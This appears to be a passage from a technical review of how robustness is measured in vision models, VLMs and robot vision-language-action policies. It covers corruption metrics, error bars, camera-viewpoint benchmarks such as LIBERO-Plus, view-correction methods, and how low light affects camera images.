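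A model can also have high effective robustness because its clean accuracy is poor. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the accuracy under the shift with a given training method minus the accuracy without it. (It is unrelated to relative corruption error.) A useful method should raise both measures. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

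### Visual gain

VLMs can answer some questions without seeing the picture, and no corruption can hurt those answers. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that broad benchmarks can contain many questions whose answers hardly change under corruption. Such questions dilute the drop. *VLM-RobustBench* measures how much a model benefits from the picture:

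visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy with the image removed

It then divides the drop by this number:

drop / visual gain

At 0% the corruption does no harm, and at 100% the model does no better with the damaged picture than with no picture. Above 100%, it would do worse with the damaged picture than with none. Enlarging the picture sixfold, the most harmful alteration on MMBench, removes 65.6% of the visual gain on average.

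*VLM-RobustBench* calls this ratio "Relative Corruption Error" (RCE), but *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) had already used that name, abbreviated rCE, for Hendrycks and Dietterich's comparison with a baseline model. A value of 50% in the older sense means that the model's error rate rises half as much as the baseline's, while in the newer sense it means that the corruption removes half the benefit of having a picture. Below, "the drop divided by visual gain" refers to the newer measure.

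Dividing by visual gain allows a fairer comparison between questions that depend heavily on the picture and questions that don't. It can also make a model that makes little use of pictures look more robust than it is. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B has the best average result of the nine models, −6.8%, which would mean that corruption slightly helps it. Its mCE is 98.9, hardly better than the reference model's 100. It answers only 31.5% of questions correctly with clean pictures, and removing the pictures lowers that by just 7.1 points.

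### Changed answers

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how steady their answers are. For the frame sequences of ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich define

flip probability = share of neighbouring frames x(j − 1), x(j) with f( x(j) ) ≠ f( x(j − 1) )

flip rate = flip probability of the model / flip probability of AlexNet

In the noise sequences, where the frames don't follow from each other, every frame is compared with the clean one instead. ResNet-18's flip probability on the scaling sequences is 15.6%, or between four and five changes of answer in 30 steps. Dividing this by AlexNet's 23.5% gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%.

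These measures suit video, where a flickering label is itself a nuisance, and they can rank models differently from mCE. For example, VGG-19, another older classifier, has a better mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9% versus 72.8%) but a worse mCE (88.9 versus 84.7).

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of VLMs, uses two related measures. The instance flip rate is the share of altered images that get a different answer from the original. Image vulnerability is the share of original images with at least one altered version that changes the answer. If testers make ten versions of each of 100 images and see 100 changed answers, the instance flip rate is 10%. Image vulnerability could range from 10%, if ten images account for all the changes, to 100%, if every image has one.

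*VLM-RobustBench* counts changes in correctness. Harmful flips are right answers that become wrong, helpful flips are wrong answers that become right, and

drop = harmful flips − helpful flips

each as a share of all questions. A drop near zero can therefore hide a good deal of change. When the researchers evened out the brightness values in the MMMU-Pro pictures, 2.7% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.6% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely moved.

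### Scores that need no labels

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measure how much corrupting a picture changes its embedding, the long list of numbers that a vision foundation model produces from it. Other programs then use the embedding to classify the picture or estimate distances in it. An embedding can be treated as a point in space, and the models in this study scale every embedding to length 1, so all the points lie on a sphere. If a corruption hardly moves the point, the programs that use it should give much the same results.

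For one picture and one type of corruption, the researchers generate versions at several strengths, including the original, and calculate how far the embeddings spread. They compare three formulas:

- cosine measure = (1 − smallest cosine similarity between any two embeddings) / 2
- Euclidean measure = largest distance between any two embeddings / 2
- DivergenceRadius = radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings

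All three measures run from 0 (no change) towards 1. The Euclidean measure is the square root of the cosine measure, so the two always rank pictures in the same order.

The researchers list five properties a good measure should have. It should stay between 0 and 1, never fall when versions are added, equal 0 when all the embeddings coincide, equal 1 when they spread evenly around the sphere, and stay the same when the space is rotated. Only DivergenceRadius has all five. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle are 120 degrees apart. The cosine measure gives 0.75 because no two point in opposite directions, but the smallest ball around them has radius 1.

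None of these measures requires labels, so a developer could apply them to unlabelled pictures from the camera in question. Across nine types of corruption, the average spread correlated strongly with the average drop in accuracy (0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset, classifier and measure). Nine types is a small sample, though, and the match was imperfect. In one of OpenAI's CLIP models, defocus blur spread the embeddings most, but glass blur lowered ImageNet accuracy more (by 9.4 points, against 8.3 for defocus blur).

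A model can also have steady embeddings and still be useless. When Liu and colleagues trained the CLIP model only to keep its embeddings steady, DivergenceRadius fell to an excellent 0.01, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.4% to 0.16%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. When they added a term that kept the embeddings of clean pictures close to the original ones, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%. A label-free score is therefore safe to use only alongside a measurement of accuracy.

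### The worst condition

Alongside its averages, *VLM-RobustBench* reports

worst-condition drop = the largest drop over all conditions tested

severe-failure rate = share of conditions in which the drop exceeds 10% of clean accuracy

InternVL3.5-4B, for instance, has a worst-condition drop of 30.5 points on MMBench and a severe-failure rate of 9.8%, or 13 of the 133 settings.

The worst-condition drop and the severe-failure rate both depend on which conditions the designers include in the suite. Adding a condition can raise the worst-condition drop but never lower it, and adding harmless conditions lowers the severe-failure rate. One questionable condition can also determine the worst-condition drop for every model. On MMBench, all nine models had their largest drop under the sixfold enlargement, which may have cropped away most of the scene.

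The threshold for a severe failure rises with clean accuracy. For Gemma-3-12B, a severe failure is a drop of more than 8.5 points on MMBench, where its clean accuracy is 85.3%, but only 3.3 points on MMMU-Pro, where it is 33.0%. Its severe-failure rate is 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro. Some of that difference comes from the lower threshold, and a drop of three or four points on a few hundred questions may be partly chance.

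### How much of a drop is chance?

A different selection of questions would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for tests of language models, and they work equally well for VLMs. For an accuracy a on n independent questions,

standard error = √( a(1 − a) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

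Suppose a model answers 765 of 869 questions correctly on clean images, or 88.0%. Under a corruption, 60 of its right answers turn wrong and 34 wrong ones turn right, so it now gets 739 right, or 85.0%. The drop is 3.0 points. If one treats the two scores as independent, the standard errors combine as

standard error of the drop = √( SE(clean)² + SE(corrupted)² )

which gives a margin of ±3.2 points. The interval runs from −0.2 to 6.2, so the drop might be nothing but chance.

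But the model answered the same questions both times. Hard questions lower both scores and easy ones raise both, so this variation cancels out when one subtracts question by question. With L for the answers lost and G for those gained, the paired margin is

margin = 1.96 × √( L + G − (L − G)² / n ) / n

For L = 60 and G = 34, the margin is ±2.2 points, so the interval now runs from 0.8 to 5.2 and excludes zero. Miller calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it requires no extra questions.

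The margin depends on the number of changed answers as well as on the drop. If 26 answers had turned wrong and none had turned right, the drop would still be 3.0 points, but the margin would be only ±1.1. Readers can't calculate the paired margin from the two accuracies alone, which is a good reason to publish the counts of both kinds of flip.

Using more questions also narrows the margin, but halving it takes four times as many. *VLM-RobustBench* uses a 20% sample of MMBench to save computing time. With all 4,329 questions, the margin in the example would shrink from ±2.2 to about ±1.0.

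Testing the same questions under more conditions is a poor substitute for testing more questions. Testing 869 questions under 133 conditions gives well over 100,000 answers, but the answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. For a model with 85% accuracy, treating all the answers as independent would give a margin of error of ±0.2 points on its average accuracy. If the model got each question either right under every condition or wrong under every condition, the margin would be ±2.4 points. The actual margin is likely to be closer to ±2.4, since most corruptions change few answers.

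Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which accounts for how much related answers agree. On one reading test with many questions per passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions together with all their variants. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test scores, supports both paired and clustered analysis.

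Some models choose their words partly at random, which adds another source of variation to their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this from the variation due to selecting questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, it puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points, and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 1 to 2 points. Random corruptions need the same treatment, so testers can draw the noise several times for each picture and average the results.

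### Why the largest drop is too large

The worst-condition drop is also too high on average. Each measured drop is the true drop plus some random error, and the condition with the largest measured drop is likely to be one where the error made the drop look larger.

Suppose none of 133 conditions did any harm and each measured drop had a standard error of one point. If the errors were independent, the largest measured drop would average about 2.6 points. In practice, the conditions share the same questions and clean score, so their errors are partly correlated and noise inflates the largest drop by less.

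Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study the same effect in comparisons of a model's accuracy across groups of people. They show that several common summaries, including the largest deviation from the average, overstate the true differences, especially when some groups are small. Repeatedly resampling the data, the usual way to get an interval, doesn't solve the problem because the resampled values centre on a figure that is already too high. In one real dataset, the differences between groups were significant under the standard summaries but not after correction. Their correction applies to the variance between groups, so it doesn't directly correct a maximum.

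If the score is the largest drop across conditions, testers can use half the questions to find the worst condition and the other half to measure its drop. This avoids the selection effect, but the margin of error is wider because the measurement uses fewer questions.

The bias matters most when many conditions have similar drops. On MMBench, the sixfold enlargement lowers some models' scores by several points more than any other alteration, so chance has little influence on which condition comes out worst for those models. Rare conditions with few pictures are more of a concern, because one of them can easily come out worst by chance.

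### What zero errors can show

The standard error formula fails when a model makes no mistakes, because a(1 − a) is then zero and so is the margin of error. Taori and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the probability of each possible count and remain valid when accuracy is at or near 0% or 100%.

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n pictures right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300 and p = 1%, this is about 5%, so 300 pictures without an error rule out error rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, the upper bound after n pictures without an error is about 3/n. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 pictures, testers would need about 30,000 independent pictures without an error for each condition the claim covers.

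### Small and negative drops on MMMU-Pro

Qwen3-VL-4B has an average drop of −6.8% of visual gain on MMMU-Pro, which *VLM-RobustBench* interprets as corruptions improving the model's performance. Since the visual gain is 7.1 points, the average improvement is about half a point, or between two and three questions out of 532. A difference this small needs a margin of error, but the paper's tables give no confidence intervals.

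The true number of questions may be smaller. The model's clean accuracy is listed as 31.5%, which doesn't match a total of 532, since 167 right answers would give 31.4% and 168 would give 31.6%. All nine clean scores fit whole numbers of right answers out of 324, so the researchers may have scored only 324 questions. In that case, the improvement is one or two questions.

On average, a corruption turned 2.4% of this model's answers from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, an apparent net gain of about 0.4 points. For a single condition with these rates, the margin of error on the paired comparison is several times larger than that gain, at ±1.9 points with 532 questions and ±2.5 points with 324.

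Accuracy rose in about three quarters of the 133 conditions, but this doesn't settle the matter, because all of them use the same questions and the same clean score. If the model happened to miss two borderline questions on the clean images, most of the corrupted runs would look better by comparison.

The visual gain of 7.1 points is also uncertain. Its margin of error is between ±5 and ±7 points if we treat the scores with and without the picture as independent. A paired analysis would probably narrow this margin, but the paper doesn't give the counts needed for one. Dividing a half-point drop by such an uncertain gain produces a percentage that looks more precise than it is.

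A real improvement is still possible, since *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* cites earlier work in which mild corruption sometimes raised VLM accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* is more cautious in its appendix, where it says that average gains of less than half a point across models may be noise. Some drops on MMMU-Pro are too large to be chance. Strong zoom blur lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 12.3 points, with a margin of about ±7 even without pairing. But even using all 2,658 questions in this version of MMMU-Pro would leave a margin of about ±0.9 points on any one condition, which is larger than the half-point gain.

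## What happens when the camera angle changes?

Programs that add blur, noise or fog alter the pixels of an existing photograph, so they cannot turn a photograph of a chair's front into one of its back. A viewpoint shift is a change in the camera's position or angle relative to the object or scene. It hides some surfaces, reveals others and changes the outlines of objects in the picture.

A little geometry shows why a filter is not enough. A point that lies X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight and Z metres in front of the camera appears in the picture at

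u = f · X / Z

where u is the distance in pixels from the picture's centre and f is the focal length, also in pixels. If the camera moves sideways by t metres, the point shifts in the picture by f · t / Z. With f = 1,000 and a move of 10 cm, a mug one metre away shifts by 100 pixels, but a wall five metres away shifts by only 20. The mug now covers a different part of the wall, and a strip of wall that used to be behind it comes into view. To compute the new picture, a program needs the distance Z for every pixel and the colour of the newly visible strip, which the old picture doesn't contain. (Turning a camera on the spot is an exception, because it reveals nothing new except at the edges of the frame. Rotating or flipping a finished image, as *VLM-RobustBench* does, reveals nothing at all.)

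Testers therefore have to render 3D models of objects, take new photographs, or work in a simulator.

### Rendering objects in random poses

For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects that ImageNet covers, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a park bench. They tested mainly Inception-v3, a Google classifier with 77% accuracy on ImageNet. They first checked that it could recognise the rendered objects in ordinary views, with the object upright and turned in steps of 30 degrees, and it was right 83% of the time.

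They then drew poses at random. Each of the three rotation angles was equally likely to take any value in the full circle, and the object could be anywhere in the camera's field of view, near or far. The median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%, which is the source of the often repeated finding that classifiers fail on 97% of an object's "pose space".

That figure depends heavily on the sampling, which counts a fire engine hanging upside down in the air as much as one standing on the road. Distance also matters, because the ordinary views placed the camera 4, 6 or 8 units from the object, while the random positions covered a range 28 units deep. If both tests used the same units, at least 70% of the random positions were farther away than any ordinary view, and at 24 units an object fills a ninth of the area it fills at 8. The correct answers clustered among objects close to the camera.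 The 3% therefore reflects both odd angles and small objects, and it doesn't estimate accuracy on real streets, where most vehicles are upright.

In a second experiment, the researchers took 100 random poses per object that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, and changed one angle or coordinate at a time to a new random value. A new angle around the vertical axis caused an error in 69% of cases, a new forward or backward tilt in 83%, and a sideways shift in 42%. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. Many of the starting poses were presumably odd already, since they came from the random sample, so this doesn't mean that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable after a turn of 8 degrees.

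AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence, but it also misclassified 99.7% of random poses, so the overlap is little evidence of a shared weakness. The object detector YOLOv3 is a more informative comparison because it was trained on a different dataset. For the 13 objects that both models cover, YOLOv3 was correct on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence and 24.5% of the poses it had misclassified, which suggests that many of the same poses are difficult for both models.

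Training on unusual poses helped little with objects outside the training set. When Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of 30 objects in unusual poses to AlexNet's training set, its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects, from classes it had trained on, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. AlexNet had mostly learned what those particular 3D models look like from all sides, rather than how a bus, for example, looks from below.

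### Searching for bad views, and photographing real objects

Randomly sampling camera positions shows how common bad views are within a chosen range. ViewFool, a 2022 method, instead searches for positions from which a classifier does badly, and ImageNet-V is a test set of images rendered from positions it found. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes these as adversarial viewpoints. As with adversarial attacks, low accuracy on them doesn't show how often a camera would end up in such a position.

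ObjectNet (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) consists of real photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes, following instructions on how to turn each object, where to put it and what camera angle to use. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photos than on ImageNet. Borji (2020) reanalysed the drop and pointed out that many of the photos contain other objects, so a classifier may name the wrong one. Cropping the photos to the intended object recovered part of the loss, but a large drop remained. Varying rotation, background and viewpoint together makes ObjectNet realistic, but the results don't show how much of the drop is due to camera angle.

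### People and models on the same poses

Some of these poses may be hard even for people to recognise. To check this, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, without a background, and asked which of two names fit each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

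| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

People given unlimited time took about two seconds per picture, and rotation made no difference to them. The five vision networks, which included some of the best available for this task, lost more than 30 points. All five were still right at least 91% of the time when the object was turned only 10 degrees from its usual pose.

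When viewing time was limited, people did no better than the networks. Each picture appeared for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern to cut off further processing. At 40 milliseconds, rotation lowered people's accuracy by 20 points, so recognising an odd pose seems to require extra processing in the brain that takes longer than a glance. Even then, people and networks made different mistakes. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other. For example, they all labelled a stretcher with thin legs a "matchstick", while most people got it right.

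The selection of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Another network, EfficientNet, had got almost half of the rotated pictures wrong (45 of 96), and the wrong option offered for these was EfficientNet's answer. In earlier work, EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses. The five networks scored 80% on the pictures EfficientNet had got right and 54% on those it had got wrong. If only 14.5% of the pictures had been the harder kind, their average would be around 76%, still far below people's score, which was equally high on both kinds.

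Gemini is the exception among the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the rotated pictures, slightly less than the smaller Flash version, and whether EfficientNet had failed made little difference to either. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a VLM, which receives the two names with the picture, may be able to check each name against the picture, as a person can. They also say Gemini's training data may have differed. The first explanation can't fully account for the result, since GPT-4o and the Claude models received the names too. Claude 3 Opus scored only 45.8%, which is below chance. This is possible because the researchers counted any reply other than the two names as wrong.

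These VLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have followed. Gemini's result already shows that at least one VLM can handle unusual poses. But Gemini only had to choose between two names, which is an easy test and doesn't show whether it could have named the objects without help.

### Views that hide the object

Michalkiewicz and colleagues distinguish accidental views, in which the camera happens to line up with the object so that its shape disappears, from views that are merely unusual. For example, a painting seen exactly from the side is a thin line, and nobody could tell what it shows. An error on an accidental view is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

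They studied nine vision foundation models, including CLIP. To find difficult views without looking at the answers, they measured how much a model's embedding changes when the camera moves slightly:

instability(v) = average of d( f(v), f(u) ) over all views u close to v

where f(v) is the embedding of the picture from view v, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. They called a view unstable if its score was among the highest 3%, and used a clustering program to divide the unstable views into accidental and unusual ones. The division is rough. It agreed with a human's labels of accidental views 78% of the time on average.

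The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings. On frames from real videos in which someone walks around an object, accuracy ranged from 94% to almost 100% for stable views, 74% to 99% for unusual views and 64% to 87% for accidental ones, depending on the model. When two models were compared, about half of the views that either marked as accidental were marked by both. For unusual views, the overlap was only 12%. This difference makes sense because an accidental view depends on the object's shape, while an unusual one depends on the model's training data. The accuracy figures for unusual views can't be used to rank the models, since each model's figure is based on different pictures.

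Only 3% of views counted as unstable, so they barely affect average accuracy. On rendered household objects, CLIP's accuracy was 89.6% for stable views and 63.2% for accidental ones. Even if all the unstable views were accidental, they would lower overall accuracy by less than one point. But a person who holds a phone at such an angle can still get a wrong answer. LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that uses CLIP to process images, described a mattress seen from an unusual angle as a computer.

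A system may be able to detect when a view is unstable. A small program could tell stable from unstable views using only that view's embedding, with 82% to 97% accuracy for the rendered objects and 72% to 77% for the video frames. An app could use such a warning to ask for a second picture from another side.

### Robot arms and LIBERO-Plus

A robot arm with a fixed camera can't take another picture from a different angle, as a person with a phone can. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a typed instruction into movements. Engineers call such a controller a policy and measure its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. Several policies have success rates above 95% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the main camera is always in the same spot.

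*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors in the LIBERO tasks to produce 10,030 variants: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, image noise, and the layout of the objects. The camera variants move the main camera up to twice as far away, swing it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees. Many robots also have a wrist camera, which stays where it was.

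*DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that each variant runs once and the total score is the success rate over all variants, so a factor with more variants has more weight. The table gives success rates for four policies. The first three columns are from Fei and colleagues, and the figures for π0.5, a newer policy, are from *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on robot training.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0.5 |
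|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LIBERO) | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 10.4% | 13.8% | 75.4% |
| Arm's starting position | 31.9% | 38.7% | 6.0% | 77.5% |
| Instruction | 79.5% | 70.5% | 58.8% | 85.6% |
| Light | 88.7% | 76.8% | 85.0% | 96.9% |
| Background | 93.3% | 93.6% | 81.4% | 94.6% |
| Noise | 75.8% | 49.9% | 79.0% | 89.7% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% | 85.7% |
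| All variants | 69.6% | 55.8% | 53.6% | 85.7% |

On original LIBERO the four policies score within three points of each other, but on the camera variants they are up to 65 points apart. Changing the lighting lowered scores by at most 19 points and did not lower π0.5's at all. Noise lowered scores by 7 to 45 points, and moving the camera lowered them by 21 to 85. These changes have no common scale, so milder camera moves or harsher lighting would give different results.

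The same policy can also score very differently from one run to another. *ΔWAM* lists a second run of π0 that reached 61.0% on the camera variants, compared with 13.8% for the first. The runs presumably differ in how π0 was adapted to LIBERO, and the gap between them is larger than most gaps between policies.

The scores for reworded instructions are high because rewording does little harm to a policy that ignores its instructions. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and on one of the four groups of tasks it did about as well as before. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

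In practice, several conditions often change at once. Suppose one change leaves a policy with 80% of its successes and another leaves it with 50%. If the two effects were independent, both together would leave 40%. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each pair of changes and found that it consistently kept a smaller share of its successes than independence would imply. Testing one factor at a time therefore makes a policy look more robust than it will be when the camera angle and lighting change together.

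### The second camera

In the table, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeds on 56.4% of the camera variants, and the version without one succeeds on 10.4%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's images with black frames, three policies with a wrist camera still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks. So a policy can do fairly well on the camera variants by relying less on the camera that moved.

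LIBERO-Plus never moves the wrist camera, but policies are at least as sensitive to shifts of that camera as to shifts of the main one. Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *AnyCamVLA* that a shift of 3 cm can halve the success rate. They moved each camera separately in LIBERO's longest tasks. π0.5 succeeded 85.6% of the time with small shifts of the main camera and 40.8% with small shifts of the wrist camera. With large shifts, those rates fell to 14.6% and 5.2%. A robot whose wrist camera has been knocked slightly out of place may therefore fail more often than its LIBERO-Plus score suggests.

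Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, blacked out the wrist camera in training and testing to measure the effect of the main camera alone. In this setup, a version of π0.5 with ordinary training succeeded on 91.1% of the original tasks but 16.8% of the camera variants. Among the variants, it did worst when the camera moved farther away (1.1%) and best when the camera only turned in place (45.7%), which fits the geometry, since turning hardly changes what is visible.

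### Training on more viewpoints

The obvious remedy is to train on many camera positions. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes and continued training an OpenVLA-OFT policy on them. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% on the camera variants and from 78.6% to 89.3% on the noise variants. When the arm started in a different position, the rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

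The same program generated the training and test scenes, so the policy had trained on the kinds of change it was tested on. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers using ImageNet-C not to train on the kinds of change it tests. This overlap may not matter to a robot's owner if the robot's cameras stay within the range covered in training, but the 92.8% is not evidence of how the policy would handle new kinds of change.

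Huang and colleagues used the training pictures more efficiently. They reset the simulator to the same moment twice and rendered it from the usual camera position and from a different one. The two pictures show the same arm and the same objects, so the right movement is identical. During training, they added a penalty whenever the policy's outputs for the two pictures differed:

total loss = error on both pictures + λ · (output for picture 1 − output for picture 2)²

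where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training on the pairs without the penalty gave 79.8% on the camera variants, and the penalty raised this to 87.2%. Success with the camera in its usual place stayed the same, at about 94%. As a check, they applied the penalty to pictures of two unrelated moments, and success collapsed to 25.8%. Merely making the outputs smoother was evidently not what had helped.

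The camera positions in this training also came from the same families as the test positions. When training left out part of the range, the penalty still helped with some of the missing positions, most clearly when the camera moved sideways around the scene. On a real robot doing three tabletop tasks, the penalty raised the success rate with cameras in new places from 53.3% to 74.4%.

By late 2026 the best results on the camera variants were above 90%. *CoRe-VLA* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a method called Anchor-Align at 96.3%. But progress has been uneven. The policy in *ΔWAM* is a world action model, which learns to predict future video as well as movements. It succeeded on 96.4% of the noise variants, more than any other policy in its comparison, but on only 60.9% of the camera variants. Design changes that do not target viewpoint may help little. *DIVA* makes OpenVLA-OFT focus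 less on irrelevant parts of the picture, which raised its total score from 69.6% to 72.6%.

Results on a second benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, suggest that the camera problem is far from solved. The benchmark applies the same seven factors to simulated two-armed robots. *ΔWAM* compares six policies on it. π0.5 did best with a moved camera, at 45.6%, but it scored only 78.4% before the change. LingBot-VA, another world action model, fell from 92.1% to 28.9% with a moved camera, but only to 89.0% with changed lighting.

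### Moving a real camera by 1.6 metres

Pan and colleagues used a physical robot arm with a wrist camera and an external camera to test the effect of camera position. They trained three policies on 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as opening a basket's lid and putting a tape measure inside. Then they moved the external camera by up to 1.6 metres, keeping it pointed at the middle of the table so that the objects stayed in view. At each distance, they tested each policy on all five tasks with three camera positions and two object arrangements, for a total of 30 attempts per policy.

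| Camera moved by | π0.5 | π0.5, corrected | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, corrected | GR00T | GR00T, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.4 m | 66.7% | 93.3% | 46.7% | 83.3% | 36.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 m | 50.0% | 93.3% | 30.0% | 80.0% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| 1.2 m | 23.3% | 83.3% | 26.7% | 73.3% | 10.0% | 83.3% |
| 1.6 m | 13.3% | 83.3% | 6.7% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 80.0% |

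Each success rate is imprecise because it comes from only 30 attempts. The 13.3% for π0.5 represents four successes, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 4% to 31%. The corrected 83.3% represents 25 successes, with an interval of 65% to 94%. The effect is still clear, because these intervals are far apart and all three policies show the same decline.

Most failures were well-executed movements at the wrong moment or on the wrong object. With the camera 1.6 metres away, 76.7% of all π0.5's attempts ended this way. In the lid task, for example, the arm picked up the tape measure while the basket was still closed. The wrist camera showed the tape measure clearly, but only the external camera showed the lid. Pan and colleagues conclude that a policy with an unfamiliar external view relies too heavily on the wrist camera. That would also explain why the wrist camera prevents so many failures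 in LIBERO-Plus, if the tasks there depend less on the order of the steps.

Their correction leaves the policy unchanged and alters the picture that it receives. The external camera measures depth as well as colour, so each pixel has a known distance Z. The program

1. uses Z to place every pixel as a coloured point in space;
2. works out where each point lies relative to the old camera position;
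3. projects the points back onto a flat picture with the formula u = f · X / Z;
4. passes the result through a small network that repairs blurred textures and wrong colours.

The policy then receives roughly the picture that a camera in the original position would have taken. The fourth step matters a great deal. Without it, π0.5 succeeded in only 50.0% of attempts at 1.6 metres, and in 83.3% with the camera in its original position, where no correction was necessary. The whole procedure increases the time for one round of computation from 244 to 478 milliseconds.

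Heo and colleagues use a similar method without a depth sensor. A separate network generates the old view directly from the new pictures and the camera positions. In simulation, π0.5 alone scored 92.4% under small shifts of the main camera and 45.0% under large ones. With the generated views, it scored 96.4% and 92.5%. Training π0.5 on many camera positions instead gave 87.6% and 86.2%, which is better than π0.5 alone under large shifts but slightly worse under small ones.

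Both methods require the camera's current position and its position during training. If someone knocks the camera and nobody measures its new position, the program will compute the wrong picture. The depth-based method also can't recover what the camera doesn't record. If a box hides a cup from the new position, the method has no points from which to draw it, and the repair network has nothing reliable to fill the gap with.

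## What happens when the light changes?

In the LIBERO-Plus simulations, changing the lighting lowered a robot policy's success by at most 19 points, far less than moving the camera. But LIBERO-Plus treats image noise as a separate factor, so its dim images have no more grain than its bright ones. With a real camera, a dim scene affects almost every step in producing the image.

### How light becomes an image

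Light from a lamp or the sun reaches a surface, and the surface reflects part of it. For a matte surface such as paper,

reflected light = reflectance × light reaching the surface × cos θ

where reflectance is the share of light that the surface sends back, and θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line at right angles to the surface. Moving a lamp changes θ for every surface in the room, so a fold in a cloth that was bright may turn dark. Glossy surfaces also have highlights, and their position depends on where the camera is.

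The lens then collects some of the reflected light:

light on the sensor ∝ reflected light × t / N²

Here t is the shutter time, which is how long the sensor is exposed to light, and N is the f-number, which is the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening (the aperture). Going from f/5 to f/16 cuts the light to about a tenth. The sensor turns the light into an electrical signal, which the camera multiplies by a gain that photographers set as the ISO number. The camera's software then reduces noise, adjusts the colours so that white paper looks white, and compresses the result into values from 0 to 255.

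In a dark scene, the camera can open the aperture, lengthen the exposure or raise the ISO. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that a wide aperture keeps less of the scene in focus, a long exposure blurs anything that moves, and a high ISO makes noise more visible. The auto-exposure program chooses among these settings, and its designers tuned it to produce pictures that people like.

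### Why darkening a file is different from dimming a lamp

Multiplying every pixel value by a number below 1 is the simplest way to imitate a dark scene, but it leaves out most of what happens in a real camera.

The main omission is noise, which grows relative to the signal as the light dims. If a pixel receives 10,000 particles of light on average, the count varies by about 100, or 1%, from one photo to the next. In light 100 times weaker, the pixel receives about 100 particles and the count varies by about 10, or 10%. Raising the gain a hundredfold restores the brightness but also multiplies the variation, so the picture is still ten times as grainy as the one taken in brighter light. The sensor's electronics add more noise, which matters more when the signal is small.

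The longer shutter time causes motion blur. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian crossing the street 10 metres away at 1.5 metres per second moves 150 pixels per second in the image. The blur is 0.15 pixels at a shutter time of 1/1000 of a second, 2.5 pixels at 1/60 and 37.5 pixels at 1/4.

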